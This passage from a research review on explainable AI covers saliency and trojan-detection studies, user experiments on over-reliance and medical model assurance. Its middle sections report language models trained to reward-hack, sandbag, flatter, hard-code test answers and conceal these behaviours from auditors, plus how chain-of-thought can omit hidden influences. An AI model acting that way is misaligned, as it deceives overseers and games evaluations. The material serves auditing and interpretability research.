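The researchers also tried TCAV, which tests how sensitive a model is to a concept the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and it produced fewer false alarms than the maps. It did not detect the blurred background even when they tested for it.

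In a final experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
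|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Even without a warning, though, people who saw a saliency map or TCAV results gave it a neutral 3, while those who saw no explanation gave it a 4. A neutral rating might be enough to make a hospital run more tests before installing a model, but nobody would know from the rating to look at the tag.

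### Trojans in image classifiers

A trojan is a planted fault that makes a model produce a particular wrong output whenever a trigger appears in the input. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, put twelve trojans into one image classifier. The network classified pictures with a smiley emoji anywhere in them as bullfrogs 96% of the time, and pictures that happened to contain a fork as cicadas 31% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the entire image, for instance by giving it the texture of jellybeans. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the trojans.

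The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods an unrealistic advantage by running them on images that already contained the trigger. Most still struggled to locate it better than an edge detector did.

They then turned to feature synthesis, which builds new images that push the network towards a chosen output. These methods can reveal a trigger that is absent from the available data. They showed the results of nine methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. With the best single method, people were right 49% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, so if everyone either recognised the trigger or guessed, about 42% recognised it. No method worked in general for the style triggers. People did best when they saw the output of all nine methods at once, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

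*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest to beat the 49% and to identify four further triggers that the organisers had kept secret. One team set a new record with images from a specially trained generator. Two of the five entries named all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Style triggers were still hard to identify.

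Both entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One listed concepts that affected the trojaned network but not an ordinary network trained for the same task. Contestants also knew which wrong label each secret trigger produced. Assessors rarely start with that much information, although a developer often has an earlier version of a model and can look for what changed.

### The 2025 audit of a language model with a hidden objective

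Investigators searching for a trojan look for an input, but those examining a language model may have to look for a general aim that affects many different answers. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published a blind audit of a language model they had trained towards reward hacking, which means pursuing high scores from the procedure that grades a model's answers in training, whether or not the answers are what its developers want. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

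Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, because the teams had to form their own hypothesis rather than pick one from a list. But that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the audit with other tools, because they now know the answer.

Marks and colleagues introduced user persona sampling, in which the investigator has a chat model write the user's next message. Training a model to hide something may affect only what it writes as the assistant, so the message it writes as the user may reveal information that its answers leave out. The researchers also used text completion, in which the model continues a piece of plain text without the chat format. Both are black-box techniques, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its activations.

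Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another auditing game in 2025 with models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models. Another group replaced the human teams with AI agents and ran them on the model from the Marks audit, which let them repeat the audit as often as they liked.

### AuditBench

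Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach from one model to 56, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods, which gave four models per behaviour.

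The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
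| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In prefilling, the investigator chooses the opening words of the model's answer. The helper model wrote many varied prompts, so the investigator received a set of results at once. Without a helper, the investigator did not use text completion at all in two-thirds of the audits where it was available.

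Tools that read or change activations were less successful than the best black-box tools. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. The researchers summarised the autoencoders' features over 50 general prompts, so the test was closer to one of a model-wide explanation than of an explanation for one answer. In a few cases the autoencoders helped a lot. For example, one set of models argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. Ordinary chat exposed this in 1 of 16 audits of one such model, compared with 8 when the autoencoder's features were added and 15 when text completion was used with a helper.

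Investigators can also fail to use good evidence that a tool uncovers. One model wrote programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for a tendency to please the user.

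Some tools made the audits worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating those faults. Agents with Petri's transcripts asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own. They found the planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 of 64 for agents that could only chat.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned from documents, perhaps because a model continuing a document may write something like its training documents. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. For the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against admitting the behaviour, no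 tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type most resembles a future model with an unplanted fault.

Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what tools reveal and what agents can use may narrow as agents improve. Better agents seem likely to ignore tools or misread summaries less often, but it is less clear that they would do better with steering, where the evidence itself was false.

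### Hints planted in questions

Researchers can also plant an influence on a single answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers then check whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought or its answer.

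Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025 and showed that a model's chain of thought sometimes leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. They did not report the chain of thought and the final answer separately. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) does so for 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an openly available model:

| Where the hint was mentioned | Share of cases |
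|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader of the full chain of thought would have seen a reference to the hint in about 88% of these cases, compared with about 33% for a reader of the answer alone. An investigator who wants to know why a model gave an answer therefore has a strong reason to ask for the full chain of thought. A company that keeps only the answers loses most of this evidence.

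The 88% probably overstates faithfulness, because the study counted a mention when keywords from the hint appeared in the text. A model might write that the user prefers B, claim to set this aside, and choose B anyway. Its chain of thought would count as mentioning the hint even though it misdescribed the hint's effect.

The 'measured share of faithful reasoning depends on how it is counted. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic classifiers to the same kind of experiment. One used a Claude Sonnet model as the judge and rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful. The other combined text patterns with a different language model and rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two differed by 43 percentage points. If two studies report different rates, the difference may therefore come from the models or only from the classifiers.

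*Lie to Me* found that models in every family it tested acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule more often than hints that worked through social pressure. This is a problem for ordinary use, because users are much more likely to state an opinion than to include a stolen answer key in a question.

Hints are also easy for a model to report, because they are written in the prompt and the model can quote them. If a lender's language model had learned in training to rate applicants from certain postcodes lower, the prompt would contain no sentence about this to quote. The hint experiments don't measure how often a model would mention that kind of learned bias in its chain of thought.

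### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because the training that plants a trojan strongly links its trigger to the output. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar worry about AuditBench. Training a model briefly on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal representations, while a natural fault may come from the whole of its training and be more spread out. If they are right, a tool that misses planted faults will probably miss natural ones too, but finding planted faults is only weak evidence that it can find natural ones.

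In other ways, planted faults are harder to find. Natural shortcuts usually have a cause that an expert might guess. A radiologist who knows that one hospital takes the sickest patients has a reason to check whether a model relies on that hospital's tag, but an expert on insects would have no reason to suspect that a fork makes a model answer "cicada". The models in AuditBench had also been trained not to disclose their planted behaviour, which is presumably not true of most commercial models. People may also want to hide a fault, and some explanation methods can be deliberately misled. Sovrano and colleagues give LIME their lowest mark for resistance to manipulation.

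Planted faults also tend to have short descriptions, such as "it flatters the user", because the researchers need a clear answer to check guesses against. A real model might be slightly too agreeable about medicine, slightly too confident about law and fine about everything else, and two careful assessors could describe that quite differently.

The largest difference from a real assessment may be that the investigator in an experiment usually knows there is a fault to find. AuditBench instructed its agent to identify a planted behaviour and did not penalise wrong guesses, so an audit with one correct guess and nine false ones counted as a success. A real assessor who reported ten faults would have to work out which were real, and the model might have none. Adebayo and colleagues included models without faults in their 2022 tests and found that false alarms were one of the main problems with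 saliency maps.

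## Experiments and interviews with people who use explanations

The agents in AuditBench knew they were looking for a fault. A loan officer who works through dozens of applications a day doesn't know which of the model's estimates are wrong, or whether any are. An explanation would be useful if it helped the officer tell when to follow the model and when to overrule it. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow a model's wrong advice, and many experiments have tested whether explanations reduce it.

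### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether an interpretable model helps with this. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula, which valued each bathroom at $350,000 and each square foot at $1,000, while others saw only its estimates. The model used either two features or eight. Every version gave the same estimates for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

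People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On average, both groups would have done better on these apartments by copying the model's estimates.

To test whether people could catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not compare the two numbers, so it added $700,000 for the extra bathrooms and set the price far too high. Contrary to what most people would expect, those who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. The test statistics imply a modest difference, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the formula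 would make the smaller correction in roughly 56% of pairs in the first experiment and 60% in the other two.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. It also largely disappeared in the fourth, when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so many numbers to read that they did not notice the apartment was unusual. A lender could copy both remedies by asking loan officers for their own view first and by flagging unusual applications. The warning would be harder to copy because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual, while a lender would need another model to find unusual applications.

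The result rests on a few very odd apartments, and the participants were laypeople who received the same fee however well they did.

### Convincing explanations of wrong advice

In several earlier studies, explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. For example, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will seem to help.

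The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as words that LIME highlighted in the review.

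On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words for the recommended answer reached 88%. No form of explanation, even one written by a person, did significantly better than the confidence figure on any task.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out. In a hypothetical example, a model is right on 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 72 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, making 84 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 76 of the right ones and rejects only 8 of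 the wrong ones. The total is still 84, but the officer now accepts 12 of the model's errors instead of 8.

On the book reviews, the explanations had the opposite effect, and people's accuracy on the model's mistakes was 5% higher than when they saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues think these mistakes were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on the model less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, whereas loan officers wait years to find out and never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

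People also liked explanations that did not make them more accurate. On the beer reviews, the best-liked explanations were written by a person and included an argument for the other answer whenever the model was unsure. Of the people who saw these, 70% found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. A company that tests explanations by asking users whether they find them helpful could easily choose ones that don't improve decisions.

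The results on the law questions are better evidence about persuasion than about explanations of models. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, unrelated to how the model had chosen. These arguments were plausible but not faithful, and people followed them.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical staff might be harder to mislead than online workers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without a model's help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

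Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a saliency map, shown as a heatmap over the X-ray. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

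| Model's help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. They estimate that heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial was too small to show whether heatmaps made things slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss, but on the central estimate about four-fifths of the loss remained.

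A heatmap over the ribs shows a doctor which part of the image the model used, but the doctor still has to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. Doctors who see only three cases also have little chance to notice that a model treats all old patients alike, which would be much easier to see in a table of several hundred. And because these were written cases, nobody could examine the patient or order another test.

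### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in full sentences, which may be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as a diagnosis without an explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

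Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). This is one of the most favourable results for explanations in medicine. Spitzer and colleagues say that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

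Their data on wrong advice do not support that claim. When both the diagnosis and the text around it were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time when it was a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, on 80% of the cases compared with 75% when it did not, so part of the gain may come from better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's errors, but it had no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

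When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, though doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. When the first diagnosis on the list and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis 80% of the time. These figures come from few cases. GPT-4 made only four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning, and its mistakes in the three formats were not all on the same patients.

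Laypeople seem easier to persuade than doctors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people diagnosed skin conditions from pictures. When the model was wrong, its answer alone lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, and an answer with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1%. Primary care doctors resisted the explanations better. With explanations, they were not significantly more accurate than with the prediction alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. That could matter in practice if doctors who are unsure ask a colleague.

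Two experiments outside medicine found a similar problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the model more, and much of the increase came when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, as in the loan officer example. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs further testing.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this is a weak safeguard because a more fluent model may contradict itself less often and still be wrong.

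### Pooled results and exceptions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who had a model and explanations did better on average than people who had no help. In studies with 7,706 participants, explanations added only a small gain over the model's output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

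The meta-analysis covers only tasks in which people choose between fixed options. Because it measures overall performance, it can't distinguish a small benefit in every case from a large benefit when advice is right, partly offset by a loss when advice is wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses an earlier meta-analysis of 74 studies, in which explanations did not account for when people and models together outperformed either alone. It argues that researchers should pay more attention to whether people learn from feedback on their decisions, which fits the book review results.

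Reviews of medical studies are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The surgeons saw the maps last, so practice may explain the small gain from adding them.

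Some explanations do help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with a model's predictions alone to 82.7% when explanations were added, although only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, when laypeople and the model were both wrong, the model's explanations moved people towards the right answer, perhaps by making them think again.

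An explanation's effect also depends on who reads it. Cau and Spano (2025) studied cases in which the model was wrong and unsure of its answer. Explanations of single outputs reduced over-reliance among people who don't particularly enjoy hard thinking but increased it among those who do. A bad explanation may therefore mislead even careful, analytical staff.

Explanations can also help people decide which cases to hand over to a model. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, some experts received an explanation of the model as a whole before choosing, for each task, whether to do it themselves or delegate it. The explanation made them better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively.

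### How practitioners use explanations

Most of these experiments gave an explanation to someone who had to make a decision, but interviews suggest that companies seldom used explanations that way. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Most explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models, and few reached the people the models affected. The study relies on what interviewees said their organisations did with explanations, so it can't show whether the engineers drew the right conclusions.

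For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular explanation tools and surveyed another 197. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Bansal and colleagues cite this kind of result as evidence that explanations can mislead data scientists into trusting a model too much when deciding whether to deploy it. Technical training evidently doesn't prevent over-reliance, although it may lead people to over-rely on the chart instead of the model's answer. Both studies describe practice in 2020, before language models became common at work.

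Some explanations are useful for checking a model but not for treating a patient. The commentary *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* mentions a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. This tells a doctor at the bedside nothing new, since the doctor already knows why the priest came, but it shows someone deciding whether to install the model that its predictions could go wrong in a hospital with different visiting habits.

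None of these experiments tested a regulator or an incident investigator at work, and their participants usually had little time. People in Bansal and colleagues' study spent about 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a law question, while an assessor can spend days on one model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did an informal version of an assessor's work when they designed the apartments on which their model would fail. They read the model's formula and saw at once that it overvalued extra bathrooms, although showing participants the same formula made them worse at catching the mistake. They note that finding the flaw would have been harder with a black box.

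## Assessing medical and other predictive models before release

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could read their apartment model's formula and see where it would fail. Assessors of medical models seldom have a readable formula. They usually have accuracy figures from test cases, and two models can have nearly identical figures while using quite different information.

### Two networks for taking patients off ventilators

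A ventilator breathes for intensive-care patients through a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long raises the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off the ventilator within the next hour. They used records of 1,839 hospital admissions for training, 229 for adjusting the networks' settings and 231 for the final test.

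| | Convolutional network | Other deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Importance of age and gender | Near zero | Higher |
| Importance of breath depth and ventilator mode | Higher | Lower |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready above a randomly chosen patient who is not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Each network is slightly ahead on one measure, so an assessor with only these figures would have no good reason to prefer either.

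The last two rows come from DeepLIFT, the attribution method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. The analysis took a minute or two on a modest computer. Both networks relied heavily on how alert the patient was, but the convolutional network relied more on factors a clinician would normally consider. McDermid and colleagues think regulators should treat such differences as critical when deciding which model to approve.

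They also warn against concluding that the convolutional network is less biased. Making a model blind to gender rarely removes the risk of bias and can increase it. For example, a breath of 400 millilitres may be normal for a small woman but shallow for a large man, so a network that makes no allowance for sex or body size could misjudge one of them. To find out whether the network works equally well for men and women, an assessor has to compare its errors for each group. The attributions only show that this comparison is worth making, and because they are averages, they could hide opposite effects of gender on different patients.

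Attributions also depend on the reference input. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, used the lowest value of every feature in the data as the reference. Their attributions therefore compare each patient with someone who has the lowest recorded heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level all at once, and such a patient is unlikely to exist.

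Jia and colleagues also tested simpler models on the ventilator task. Their convolutional network scored 0.923 on the ROC measure, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. The network would rank a patient who is ready below one who is not about 8% of the time, and logistic regression would do so about 17% of the time. Under Rudin's argument, the hospital would have to weigh this loss of accuracy when considering a readable model, though Jia and colleagues did not try every kind.

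### A pneumonia model that was accurate and dangerous

One kind of model they left out did very well on another medical task. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used it to revisit a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 on the ROC measure, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the project team decided the network was too risky to use.

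Their reason was that a less accurate system, whose rules people could read, had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Doctors the team asked said this rule was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs and retraining. But they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

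Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on 14,199 patients' records, about 70% for training and the rest for testing. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where *p* is the estimated probability of death and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a coloured grid. A doctor can look at every part of the model separately. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on this task readability cost nothing in accuracy.

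The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more intensive care, but wanted someone to investigate before changing the model.

The curve for heart rate showed a different problem. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. If a hospital's software entered the real figure, say 80, the model would be predicting in a range where it had no data.

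A higher test score would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model scores higher on the test for predicting these patterns. He considers the model suitable for a health insurer, which may only need to know how patients fare under existing care. Someone has to repair the model, by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it, before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment. The repair would probably lower the model's score on the old test data, so an assessor who picked the version with the highest score would choose the dangerous one.

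Doctors could tell that the rule was dangerous because they knew how hospitals treated these patients. The explanation alone did not show this. Nobody confirmed the danger by experiment, since that would have meant withholding care from people with asthma. The evidence for the chest pain and lung disease patterns is weaker, because Caruana and colleagues had only a plausible guess about the cause.

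### X-ray models that recognised the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. One dataset combined 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 from a single American hospital. About three-quarters of the smaller collection showed patients with COVID-19, while none of the hospital's X-rays did. A network could therefore score well by using any consistent difference between the two sources to recognise where an image came from. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in an account by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school.

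DeGrave and colleagues first tested the networks on X-rays from other sources. Networks trained on either of two datasets scored above 0.99 on the ROC measure for new images from their original sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 for images from the other dataset. Simpler models, including logistic regression, showed the same kind of drop, so the networks' complexity did not cause it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

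The drop showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. The researchers then used two kinds of explanation:

- Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image.
- A second type of neural network learned to alter X-rays of patients without COVID-19 so that they resembled those of patients with it, and the reverse. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed the letters and changed the borders.

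DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the letters mattered by swapping them between images. When they replaced the letter in one COVID-19 patient's X-ray with a letter from an image without the disease, the network's odds in favour of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1. The network still classified the image as positive, so the letter was only one of the features it used. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of an image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 X-rays, raised the odds.

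The swap matters because saliency maps can be misleading. In the hospital-tag experiments described earlier, the maps highlighted the tag even for sound models. Here the researchers used the maps to identify a feature the model might be relying on, then tested it by changing only the image.

It is unclear how many patients such models affected. Imaging Technology News cites evidence that several hospitals installed one of them, COVID-Net, but nobody knows whether the hospitals used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors had laboratory tests for the virus.

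Researchers have since developed ways to look for shortcuts in the data without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers built to respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a classifier can separate X-rays with and without COVID-19, the data contain a shortcut based on that property. COVIDx, an early public dataset, contained shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals did not. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, such as differences in how patients were positioned.

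In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* applied the same idea to large collections of images. It presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that checks and standardises X-rays before developers train a model on them. The tools produce statistics about the collection and flag images for people to examine. Checks like these can remove a problem before a model learns it. They work for problems that somebody has already thought of, and studies such as DeGrave's are one way to find new ones.

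### How explanations enter an assurance case

A regulator needs an argument that the model is safe, not only a list of worrying or reassuring findings. In an assurance case, the developer breaks the main safety claim into narrower claims, each of which needs evidence. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree so that a reviewer can find any branch that lacks support.

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable branch of an assurance case for the claim that a model is interpretable enough for its use. The developer must show that the method gives the right kind of explanation and is faithful enough, that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, and that they can understand its format. A faithful chart would fail the second requirement if a doctor needed it at the bedside but it was available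 only on an engineer's computer.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system from the AI company DeepMind that detects eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently the patient should see a specialist. Clinicians work in a similar way, and they can compare the map with the scan. Ward and Habli regard the map as a faithful explanation by definition, because it is a step in the system's process.

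That is true of the two-step structure, but it doesn't explain much about what happens inside each step. The second network could still draw a strange conclusion from a correct map. The design does limit shortcuts, because the second network never receives the original scan. It can't use something like a clinic's label unless the first network carries it into the map.

Jia and colleagues built part of a safety argument for their ventilator network. Its main claim was that the network met the requirement for timely predictions. Explanations supported some of the narrower claims:

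| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Training examples that most influenced one prediction |
| Predictions rest on clinically valid factors | Average attributions, checked by clinicians and against published research |
| Predictions are robust | Counterfactuals for one patient |

The evidence about training concerned patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. Doctors may have removed it too early, so these cases might teach the network to do the same. Jia and colleagues trained one version with these patients and one without, and randomly picked a test patient from those on whom the two disagreed. The version without them correctly predicted that the patient still needed the ventilator. For the other version, they estimated how giving a training example *z* slightly more weight would change the error on the test patient:

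influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights, for the test patient or the training example, and H describes how the gradient of the total training error changes with the weights. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples were patients who had needed the tube again, and the researchers left such patients out of the final version.

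The choice is medically reasonable, but three examples out of 15 for a single patient are weak evidence for it. A reviewer would want both versions compared on many patients, especially those whose tubes had to go back in, because a hospital most needs the network to recognise those patients.

The evidence for robustness is also weak. In the counterfactuals the researchers found, at least five of the patient's 25 features had to change before the prediction flipped, but a search like this does not prove that four changes could not be enough. Jia and colleagues accept that one patient is too few and mark this part of the argument as unfinished. They also say the whole argument would not justify using the network on patients, and that developers would often need clinical trials. If the developers update the network, they have to produce the explanations again.

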